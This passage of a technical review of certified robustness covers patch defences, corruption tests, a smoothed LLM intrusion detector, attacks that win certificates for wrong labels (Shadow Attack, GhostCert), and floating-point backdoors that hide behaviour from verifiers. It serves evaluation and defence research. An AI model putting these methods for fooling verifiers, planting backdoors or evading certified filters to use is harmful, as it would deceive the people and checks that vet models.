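| MNIST, 25 pixels | 59.7% | 53.6% | 55.2% | 32.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 pixels | 50.8% | 48.6% | 49.8% | 46.1% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 36.9% | 35.7% | 36.3% | 32.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 pixels | 30.3% | 30.1% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 25.1% |

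They call the result surprisingly good, which seems fair for CIFAR-10. Rectangles lowered certified accuracy by up to eight points, partly because some had slightly more pixels than the square, and every other shape lowered it by less than five. On MNIST, however, a line of 25 pixels cut certified accuracy from 59.7% to 32.4%.

The benefits of training carried over to other shapes here, but the certificates did not, so each figure in the table had to be calculated separately for its shape. An evaluator who had only the certificates for five-by-five squares would not know whether the network resists a line of 25 pixels. But computing new certificates doesn't require retraining the model, so an evaluator could reasonably ask for a dozen shapes.

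Other patch defences depend far more on the patch's shape. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) have a network classify an image many times, each time from one narrow vertical band with the rest blanked out, and count the votes. On CIFAR-10, the bands are four pixels wide and one starts at each of the 32 columns. A patch five pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. At worst, the attacker moves all eight votes from the winning class to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. With this rule, they certified 57.58% of images against five-by-five patches, nearly twice Chiang and colleagues' 30.3%.

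A patch flattened to 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches 27 bands. A safe lead would have to exceed 54 votes, but there are only 32 bands, so this rule cannot prove any image safe. A patch 12 pixels wide and two high touches 15 bands and requires a lead of more than 30 votes, which is nearly impossible. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, measured certified accuracy close to 0% for both shapes.

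Metzen and Yatsura's own defence, BagCert, takes its votes from seven-by-seven-pixel squares at 1,024 positions. A patch of width w and height h can affect at most (w + 6) × (h + 6) of these votes, which is 121 for the five-by-five square and 210 for the long, flat patch. Without retraining, BagCert certified 60% of images against the square and at least 40% against 24-pixel rectangles of any proportions. The two defences are nearly equal against square patches, but, as they note, an attacker has no reason to prefer squares.

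Both defences work better when only the patch size changes. Levine and Feizi found that the best band width didn't seem to depend on patch size, and a single BagCert network performed close to the best possible for square patches of every size tested, up to ten by ten.

### Corruptions and other kinds of attack

Levine and Feizi also tested their patch-certified model against small changes to every pixel, which its certificates don't cover. This was a plausible weakness because such changes reach all the bands at once, whereas a square patch reaches only a few. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the certified model did somewhat worse under a 50-step ℓ∞ attack than a model with no defence. They describe the effect as not dramatic, and it comes from a single attack.

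Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, tested networks on corruptions instead of attacks. They trained networks on MNIST to be provably robust at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, then evaluated them on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption that none of the networks had seen in training. These networks generally did better than conventionally trained ones, but the results varied greatly with the corruption. The provably robust networks did especially well on images reduced to outlines, while adversarially trained networks beat the provably robust ones on images with a stripe across them. Both kinds failed when the brightness changed.

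An ℓ∞ certificate covers uniform brightening as long as the change stays within the budget. Mao and colleagues' networks had certified accuracies of about 94% at a budget of 0.3, so they could not have done badly on brightness changes smaller than that. The brightness corruption on which they did badly presumably changes many pixels by more than 0.3. If so, their robustness was almost complete within the budget but collapsed somewhere beyond it.

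Mao and colleagues also found no strong correlation between how networks ranked on certified accuracy and how they ranked on handling corruptions. Training for the larger budget made little difference in most cases. A certification body therefore couldn't use certified accuracy to judge general robustness, even when comparing networks of the same design.

Their measure can also mislead, because it divides a network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. This matters little on MNIST, where every network classifies about 98% or 99% of clean images correctly. But they report consistent results on CIFAR-10 too, where a network trained to be provable at 8/255 may classify only about half of clean images correctly. If such a network scored 54% on clean images and 49% on corrupted ones, its ratio would be 0.91. A conventional network that fell from 91% to 73% would have a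 lower ratio, 0.80, but would still classify many more corrupted images correctly.

Corruption tests also don't simulate an attacker. The corruptions in MNIST-C don't depend on the model being tested, whereas an attacker would try many strengths and combinations and keep whichever worked. There is little direct evidence on how certified models perform against an attacker who searches for the worst rotation, colour change or blur. An evaluator who cares about those attacks should run them on the product.

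### A certified intrusion detector

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, compares measured and certified robustness on network traffic instead of images. An intrusion detector reads a summary of network traffic and decides whether it is normal or part of an attack. Li's detectors are eight-billion-parameter language models fine-tuned to read the summary as text. An attacker can directly set some of the summary's numbers, such as packet sizes and port numbers, but can't set others, such as the number of bytes the target sends back. Li applied randomized smoothing only to the numbers the attacker can set directly, using noise of standard deviation 0.25 and 200 noisy copies to calculate each radius.

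Li then tested the smoothed detectors on two sets of traffic data, using attacks prepared on a different kind of model, a collection of decision trees.

| Traffic data | Attack budget, ℓ∞ | Still correct under attack | Certified at the same number, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.05 | 91.4% | 67.5% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 91.4% | 59.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 98.4% | 81.7% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 100.0% | 70.0% |

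Measured robustness exceeds certified accuracy by 17 to 32 points in every row. Li calls this a consistency check and warns against reading it as proof that the certificates cover the attacks.

Part of the gap arises because the two columns use different denominators. The measured figure is a share of the samples that the detector classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy is a share of all samples, with errors and abstentions counted as failures. The smoothed detector in the CIC-IDS-2018 rows classifies about 79% of samples correctly without an attack. As a share of all samples, the measured 91.4% becomes roughly 72%, and the gap in the top row shrinks from 24 points to about five.

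The norms also differ, since the attacks are bounded in ℓ∞ and the certificates in ℓ2. The CIC-IDS-2018 summaries contain 14 numbers that the attacker controls, so an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can have an ℓ2 size of up to 0.05 × √14, or 0.187. Many of the attacks may therefore have gone beyond the radius in the right-hand column. In the rows for a budget of 0.15, an attack that used the whole budget would have an ℓ2 size of 0.56 on CIC-IDS-2018 and 0.75 on HIKARI-2021. With 200 noisy copies, no certificate in this set-up can have a radius above 0.46, so such attacks lie outside every certificate. The detectors still resisted more than nine in ten.

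That is good evidence of carry-over only if the attacks were strong, and they probably weren't. Tripling the attack budget didn't lower measured robustness on either data set, and on HIKARI-2021 robustness rose slightly. Athalye and colleagues count it as a sign of a failing attack when a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Li's attacks were also fixed in advance and weren't adapted to the smoothing. Measured robustness could be far lower against an adaptive attacker.

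The geometric penalty is √14, or about 3.7, which is more encouraging than the 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image. Li calculated how many samples have a certified radius large enough to cover every ℓ∞ attack at 0.05.

| Traffic data | Language model | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.05 | Certified against ℓ∞ changes of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3 | 76.2% | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3 | 67.5% | 55.0% |
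| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3 | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The right-hand column does not depend on any attack. It shows that an ℓ2 certificate can provide useful information about an ℓ∞ attacker when the input contains only a few dozen numbers. The percentages are based on 160 samples for CIC-IDS-2018 and 120 for HIKARI-2021, so they could be off by several points. They also leave out features such as average traffic rates, which an attacker can influence by changing behaviour over time, because Li excluded these features from the threat model.

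### Models trained only on attacks

Many studies of whether robustness to one kind of attack transfers to another use adversarially trained models, whose robustness is not proven. Their results suggest how much transfer to expect from certified models, but they shouldn't count as evidence about those models, because adversarial and certified training can have different side effects, as the corruption tests show.

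In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each version at every budget with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
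| 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Hou and Liu emphasise that a model usually does best, or nearly best, at the budget it was trained on. The table also shows considerable carry-over to other budgets. Training at 2/255 raised accuracy under an attack at 8/255, four times the training budget, from 0% to 28.68%. But this is the easiest kind of transfer, since the norm stays the same and only the size of the change differs. The figures are also upper bounds, and a stronger attack would probably lower them.

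If a certified network behaved in the same way, its accuracy would decline gradually beyond the certified radius. That would be reassuring, but the robustness score would again depend on the attack and lack the certificate's guarantee.

### Is certifying norm-bounded robustness still worthwhile?

Mangal and colleagues studied this question in 2023 because the research had led to little practical change. Companies were deploying models they knew to be vulnerable, and few were using certified defences. Critics had also objected that norm-bounded threat models are unrealistic. These models exclude attacks such as rotating a picture or putting a sticker on it, yet they assume the attacker can set every pixel exactly, which few real attackers can do.

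Mangal and colleagues defend the research on several grounds. Like Carlini and colleagues, they regard norm-bounded robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They also argue that vulnerability to invisible noise suggests a model relies on the wrong features, and they compare such a model to one that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Finally, they argue that methods developed for norms, such as the bounds on a rotation's angle, provide the basis for proofs about other changes.

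The best argument for certificates based on distances between pixel values is that nobody has a formal alternative. Ideally, a certificate would prove that the prediction stays the same for every image that means the same to a person, but that set has no mathematical definition. A second neural network could judge whether two images mean the same, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless. Pixel distances are a crude measure, but they can be used in a proof.

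They also reject the idea that robustness must reduce accuracy. If images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, then some function classifies all of them correctly, is robust at budget ε and has a Lipschitz constant small enough to make its robustness easy to prove. This shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train it. The best certified networks for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 still misclassify more than 40% of clean images.

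Cullen and colleagues, writing two years later, mention the paper only in passing, but several of their arguments bear on it. They say current certificates are often too small to rule out even imperceptible changes. This challenges the central claim of the minimum-requirement argument, and the arithmetic supports them, since a certificate of radius 1 on ImageNet would not have ruled out the attack on the panda. In response to the view that any gain in robustness is worth having, they accept that it is a gain but repeat their warning about complacency. They also object that an altered input can obtain a certificate of its own, which raises separate questions.

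The complacency argument is a claim about how people behave, but Cullen and colleagues present no data on this. They list the effect of such language on users as a topic for research. Mangal and colleagues' argument also has a gap, because even if every secure model must be robust to small changes, it doesn't follow that every secure model must have a proof. The leading network on RobustBench has no proof, and it is probably much more robust at 8/255 than any certified network. A certification body that refused every model without a proof would exclude some of the best ones.

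The case for norm-bounded proofs is strongest where the threat model matches what an attacker can do. Li's detector comes closer to this than a camera does, because the attacker controls a short list of numbers. But limiting the certificate to those numbers didn't always increase the share of samples certified. On CIC-IDS-2018, Li certified 76% of samples with LLaMA3 by adding noise only to the numbers the attacker controls, compared with 57% for a version trained and certified with noise on every number. On HIKARI-2021, the narrower certificate covered 82% of samples and the broader one 99%.

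## Can a manipulated input receive a valid certificate?

A manipulated input can receive a valid certificate because a prover shows only that the model's prediction stays the same for inputs near the one it receives. It doesn't check whether the prediction is right or whether somebody altered the input beforehand.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

Researchers define the robustness radius in two ways. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) measures the distance from a test image to the nearest input that the model labels incorrectly, so a misclassified image has a radius of zero. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the usual certified radius, which depends on the model's prediction and not on the true label. Only the second definition works for a deployed model, because nobody knows the true label of a live input.

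The small network from the interval-bound example assigns the input (0.5, 0.2) to class 2, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. Suppose an attacker lowers the second number to −0.3, and a person would still say class 2. The scores become 0.8 and 0.2, so the network assigns the altered input to class 1. That answer can't change until the second number gets back to zero, so the wrong answer has a certified radius of 0.3, larger than the 0.2 for the right one.

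The two certified regions can't overlap, because an input in both would have two predictions. So to get a certificate of radius r′ for a wrong answer, an attacker has to change an input with certified radius r by at least r + r′, which is 0.5 here.

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate's existence doesn't establish whether anyone attacked the input, because both correct and incorrect predictions can receive certificates. As an extreme case, they describe a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with probability 0.75. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 would give every input a radius of about 0.34, including the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Raising σ to 5 would increase every radius to about 3.4 without improving the classifier.

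The theorem shows only that both cases are possible. If adversarial examples rarely received certificates, a certificate would still be decent evidence that an input had not been manipulated.

### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that adversarial examples can earn certificates quite easily. PGD keeps its changes within a norm budget, so it can't succeed on an image with a certificate for that budget. Their Shadow Attack has no such budget. It looks for a change δ that maximises

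loss − λc × C(δ) − λtv × TV(δ) − λs × Dissim(δ).

C penalises an overall shift in colour, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and Dissim penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The λs weight these penalties. The resulting change is large in the ℓ2 norm but smooth and nearly colourless, like a faint shadow across the picture.

To get a certificate from randomized smoothing, an attacker needs most of the noisy copies of an image to receive the same wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies. The attack found an adversarial example whenever the classifier hadn't abstained on the original image. In one case, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius.

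| Images | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

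Attacked images would be hard to filter out even when their radii are smaller on average. At σ = 0.50 on ImageNet, the radii of natural and attacked images both have standard deviations of about 0.2. If the radii were normally distributed, rejecting every image with a radius below 0.5 would reject about three in ten natural images and still accept about a quarter of the attacked ones.

The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method based on interval bounds. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, nine small networks correctly classified and certified 28% of natural CIFAR-10 images on average, and misclassified and certified 33% of the attacked ones. A certificate from such a network is therefore very little evidence that an image has not been manipulated. For the 2/255 budget, the preprint's text gives a success rate of roughly 15%, but its table implies 46% to 50%, so neither figure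 is reliable.

All these certificates are true, since the prediction does stay the same within the stated radius. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) describes a separate problem, in which crafted inputs made a certifier issue false certificates.

### Certified errors with smaller changes

In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) found that a manipulated image can receive a certificate with much smaller changes than the Shadow Attack's, which might make the manipulation harder to catch by other means. Their attack, GhostCert, alters only the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier, and follows the outlines of objects so that the edits look natural. In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained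 a radius of 1.14 with a change of ℓ2 size 13.28, while GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a change of size 4.

Vo and colleagues tested each defence on 100 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly and certified. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded nearly every time and the Shadow Attack about 40% of the time. When the attacks had to produce a specific wrong label, GhostCert succeeded over 80% of the time and the Shadow Attack just over 20%. DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying, was the most resistant defence, but at σ = 0.25 GhostCert's success rate against it still rose from 30% to 100% as the attack budget grew from 2 to 10.

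In a user study, participants picked GhostCert's pictures as more natural than the Shadow Attack's in 58% to 74% of choices. This comparison between two attacks doesn't show that people would fail to notice GhostCert's changes in normal use.

Failed attacks could still cause harm by making the network abstain. With a budget of 2 and σ = 0.5, attempts to obtain a particular label made a single smoothed network abstain on 84% of images. If a face-recognition gate called a guard whenever it had no certificate, an attacker could trigger frequent calls.

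### How certificates help an attacker search

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used certified radii to find adversarial examples. The certificate at the original input rules out adversarial examples within its radius, so the attacker can start searching outside it. Once the attacker finds an input that gets a wrong answer, the certificate at that input shows how far they can move back towards the original while keeping the wrong answer.

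In the two-input network, the radius of 0.2 means that an attacker gains nothing by trying smaller changes. Suppose the attacker moves from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.5, −0.3) and receives a certificate with a radius of 0.3. They can then raise the second number almost to zero without testing the points in between. The attacker has used two certificates to reduce the change from 0.5 to just over 0.2, the smallest that works.

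On real networks the search is less tidy. Cullen and colleagues compared their attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers, here with σ = 0.5.

| Images | Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 size | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Using certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | Using certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 |

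On CIFAR-10, using certificates made the changes about 10% smaller and the search four times as fast, which helps the attacker but is not a severe setback for the defender. The ImageNet medians aren't directly comparable, because each covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, and PGD succeeded on many more. The images on which only PGD succeeded may well have needed larger changes.

Cullen and colleagues recommend that a deployed system release only the predicted class. Hiding the radius alone wouldn't help, because anyone who knows σ and the class probabilities can calculate the radius. The advice is sensible and has little downside, but it does nothing against a white-box attacker, who can compute certificates without the owner's help.

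Evaluators can use the same attack to measure how conservative a certificate is. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples lay about 56% beyond the certified radius on average, which leaves fairly little room for a better proof to enlarge it. Attackers can also use provers to certify that their adversarial examples work. The method in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2022) finds a region of inputs and proves that every input in it is adversarial.

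### When the right answer changes inside the region

The Shadow Attack and GhostCert move an image out of its original certified region. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed what an image showed while keeping it inside the region. They call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. The model still gives its original answer, as the certificate guarantees, but that answer is now wrong.

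One of the networks tested, a classifier of handwritten digits, had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. This budget is very large, since it lets an attacker raise black pixels from 0 to 0.4 and lower white ones from 1 to 0.6. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

For each image, an automated attack searched for the digit of another class that was nearest after small shifts and rotations, then moved the image towards it. One of the researchers edited 50 random test images by hand within the same budget. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

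The network kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples, but it agreed with the people's labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy only if the correct label can't change within the budget. Judged by the people's labels, this network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 is probably 12% or less, although the proof of 87% certified accuracy is correct.

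Training for robustness made the problem worse. On the automated examples that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the human labels 51% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at a budget of 0.3 agreed 16% of the time.

For photographs, the usual budgets are probably too small for this to matter much yet. Tramèr and colleagues cite ℓ∞ changes of 16/255 that make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and changes of 25/255 that fool people on CIFAR-10. Both are well above the common budget of 8/255. In their own ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, far beyond any radius current networks achieve. Pictures of small objects are more vulnerable, because hiding the object takes only a small change.

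Adding a few words to a text may change whether it should be judged harmful. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request followed by a few words asking the model not to answer it. A reader could reasonably consider the full text harmless, but a filter certified to keep its verdict whatever words somebody appends would have to keep calling it harmful.

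A better distance measure won't easily solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because the measure could be used to classify any input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### The charge of "security theater"

Cullen and colleagues base much of their case against current certificates on certified errors. Researchers often describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the original prediction is right. A company that took this description literally might accept certified inputs without further checks, including certified adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues argue that current certification methods give a deployer reliable information about a particular input only when they fail to certify it.

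Cullen and colleagues repeat their warning about complacency in response to the view that any improvement is worth having. They also argue that managers and customers will hear about the guarantees and are likely to overestimate them without a clear explanation, even if certificates are still a tool for specialists, who understand the limits.

I think the value of a certificate check is understated. If a system rejects every input without a certificate of radius ε, an attacker has to change a correctly classified input by more than ε to get a wrong answer accepted. If the original input also has a certificate of radius ε, the change has to be at least 2ε.

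But a larger change isn't necessarily harder for the attacker to make. The median change of 0.83 on CIFAR-10, spread evenly over the image, is less than four of the 255 colour steps per value, and finding it took half a second. For a photograph, the certificate makes the attack almost no harder. An attacker on a computer network may have much more difficulty, because changing packet sizes or port numbers too far can stop the attack from working.

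### What a user can infer

Suppose a live picture comes with a certificate of radius 0.5. If somebody altered it by less than 0.5, the original lies inside the certified region, so the model would have given the original the same label. The user can therefore rule out that a change smaller than 0.5 caused the answer. The answer may still be wrong, either because the model misclassified the original or because somebody made a larger change. A missing certificate could result from an attack, a difficult picture or a weak prover.

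Certified accuracy over a test set counts only correct predictions. A figure of 35% at a budget of 8/255 therefore means that the model should correctly classify about 35% of new images from the same source under any attack within that budget, assuming the right answers don't change. The figure doesn't show which images those are.

Averages can also hide examples with very small certified radii. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes a smoothed classifier whose training data included 1% "canaries", examples planted for an audit. Overall robust accuracy changed only modestly, but the canaries had a mean certified radius of 0.061, compared with 0.449 for regular examples.

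Mangal and colleagues distinguish between measuring certified accuracy on a test set and checking each live input, with the model abstaining when the check fails. Suppose a prover certifies 40 of 100 test images at budget ε, and the model classifies 36 of those 40 correctly. Certified accuracy is 36%, and an untouched live image that receives a certificate has about a 90% chance of being classified correctly.

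That 90% doesn't hold under attack. An attacker can take a picture that the model already gets wrong and move it further into the wrong class until it receives a certificate. With changes of at most ε, they can't get a wrong label certified for a picture that the model gets right.

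## Can a certificate be false for the model that is deployed?

A robustness certificate can be false for a deployed model even if the proof behind it is correct. Most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the computers that run networks round the result of almost every calculation. The resulting error is usually tiny, but a dishonest supplier can make it large, and can also plant backdoors that don't depend on rounding.

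### Why one network gives different answers

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and a separate exponent. The float32 format keeps 24 digits and float64 keeps 53. Above 2^53, about nine quadrillion, float64 can store only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the steps:

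(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

A neuron adds up many products, often thousands, in an order that depends on the software library and the processor. On parallel hardware the order can change from one run to the next. Because each addition is rounded, two customers with identical weights may be running slightly different functions, neither of which exactly matches the function in the proof. The prover is also a program, so rounding can cause errors in its calculations too.

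### The first false certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming. They started from 32 certified MNIST images and 32 certified CIFAR-10 images. Most certified images have some margin, so Jia and Rinard darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the input within the allowed perturbation that came closest to changing the prediction, and added random noise of about 0.0000002 per pixel to that input until rounding error changed the predicted class.

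They tested five implementations of the same network, all from the standard library PyTorch. Among the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found 82 adversarial examples that MIPVerify had ruled out. An implementation that trades accuracy for speed accounted for 32 of the 82. Some of the other attempts failed only because the verifier ran out of time, so they aren't evidence that those certificates were true.

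CROWN, an incomplete prover, did better, but only because it was more conservative. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. However, it also produced a false certificate for a small network that Jia and Rinard designed.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a switch built from the kind of sum shown above. One neuron adds a huge number, subtracts it and adds 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer, but the verifier's solver loses the 1 to rounding and concludes that the neuron is always zero. The researchers connected this switch to a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the network changed each prediction to the next digit, so a 3 became a 4.

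An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can brighten that pixel in any test image, so the network's true robust accuracy was zero. MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% of images were misclassified or open to attack, the same figure as for the original network. The huge number would look suspicious to anyone reading the weights, but Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights, and the verifier still missed the vulnerability in nearly every test.

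Zombori and colleagues propose a defence in which the evaluator changes every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size, so that the two huge numbers no longer cancel. About half the time, this disables the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it, and in one such test it did so on 98.3% of images. The network's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. They suggest approving the altered network instead of the original, so that the approval is valid even if the change has disabled the backdoor. This would take a certification body very little effort, but the researchers expect other numerical attacks to get round it.

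### Theoretical and practical soundness

Careful provers avoid the solver's mistake by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the final range always contains the exact answer. Szász and colleagues argued in 2025 that this isn't enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce.

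In the sum with 2^53, a careful prover that subtracts first gets a range from 1 to 1, which contains the exact answer. A deployed network that adds the 1 first outputs 0, which is outside that range. The prover's range is correct for the calculation it analyzed, but the customer's computer performs the operations in a different order.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of the environment they run in, such as the precision of the numbers or the order of addition. These networks change their answers in a chosen environment and behave normally elsewhere. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including ones with sound bounds on the exact output. Because the trigger is the computing environment rather than the image, attacking the model in a laboratory wouldn't reveal the changed answers either, unless the laboratory had the same set-up as the customer.

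The number of ways to add up a list grows exponentially with its length, so checking every order is infeasible. A practically sound prover needs a single error bound that holds for every order.

### False certificates from a verified certifier

Tobler et al. had already built a certifier that avoids rounding errors of its own by working in exact fractions, and a machine-checked proof shows that the program does what it should. It applies the Lipschitz test, margin > L × ε, but still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray, one of the certifier's developers, tested whether rounding in the network matters. It might not have, because Lipschitz bounds usually understate robustness and could have left enough slack to absorb the rounding.

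For ordinarily trained networks, the slack was enough in practice. Murray attacked every certified test image at the radii normally used for these networks and found no false certificate. He found 30 false certificates for each of three float32 networks, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

He then altered the network as a hostile supplier might, adding a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In float32, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and then subtracting it gives 0.3125. Such rounding errors made the difference between the network's output and the exact output about a million times larger.

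The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray refuted 24 of those certificates.

| Images | ℓ2 budget | False certificates found, ordinary weights | False certificates found, altered weights | Share of the altered network's certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
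| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

Fashion MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes. The counts are lower limits, since a better search might refute more certificates. Every altered picture was an 8-bit image, so an attacker could have saved it as a normal file. Even a 0.25% share of false certificates matters, because an attacker can look for them in advance and use only those.

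A buyer would hardly notice the change to the MNIST network by measuring its accuracy, but would find constants of a million by looking at the weights, unless the supplier had disguised them, as Zombori and colleagues did.

### The repair and its cost

Murray's repair adds an allowance for rounding to the certifier's test. An input now gets a certificate only if

margin − L × ε − (E1 + E2) > 0.

The certifier computes the rounded margin at the original input, and the exact margin there may be smaller by up to E1. The exact margin can fall by at most L × ε between that input and any other within the budget. Rounding can then reduce the margin at the other input by up to E2. Suppose the rounded margin at the original input is 0.50 and L × ε is 0.30. The old test certifies the input, and the new test also certifies it if E1 and E2 are 0.05 each, but not if they are 0.12 each.

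To find the allowances, the certifier follows the largest possible error through the network. If D is the error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most

α × D + β,

where α is roughly the most that the layer can stretch a change and β is the new rounding error it adds. The bound on each sum holds for every order of addition, which deals with one of the features that Szász and colleagues exploited. The certifier also has to check that no number grows too large for the format.

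These are worst-case figures, and real errors are usually much smaller. Before deployment, the developer can run the same network in both float32 and float64 and measure the difference at each test image. This gives tighter allowances that are still valid.

| Images or data | ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy, exact arithmetic assumed | With worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
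| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST (handwriting, 62 classes) | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |

The repair has almost no drawback on most of these tasks, but a large one on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the input, whereas the benefit of a certificate depends on the budget ε. Measured in ℓ2, the CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times the size of ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The design of the CIFAR-10 network doesn't explain the larger drawback, because the EMNIST network in the last row has the same hidden layers.

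The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It certified nothing on the altered networks, which is the safe response. An evaluator should be suspicious of a network with good accuracy and no certificates. The certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knew of for networks this size, is practically useless in its standard float32 mode on four of the five image networks he tried. In that mode, it certified 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images.

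The repair has no drawback in float64, but in float16, which keeps only 11 significant bits, neither tool certified any inputs. This is a serious limitation because developers often run large networks in 16-bit formats to save memory and time.

### What remains unverified

Murray wrote the mathematics in Rocq, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs assume several textbook facts about matrices, which seems harmless. The certifier that produced the figures is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. In exact-arithmetic mode it gave the same outputs as Tobler et al.'s verified certifier on the three image networks, but this comparison doesn't test the new rounding allowances. Claude Code and ChatGPT helped write the proofs and the Python. This matters little for the proofs, since a computer checks them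 and Murray reviewed the definitions and theorem statements, but anyone relying on the Python has to trust Murray's audit.

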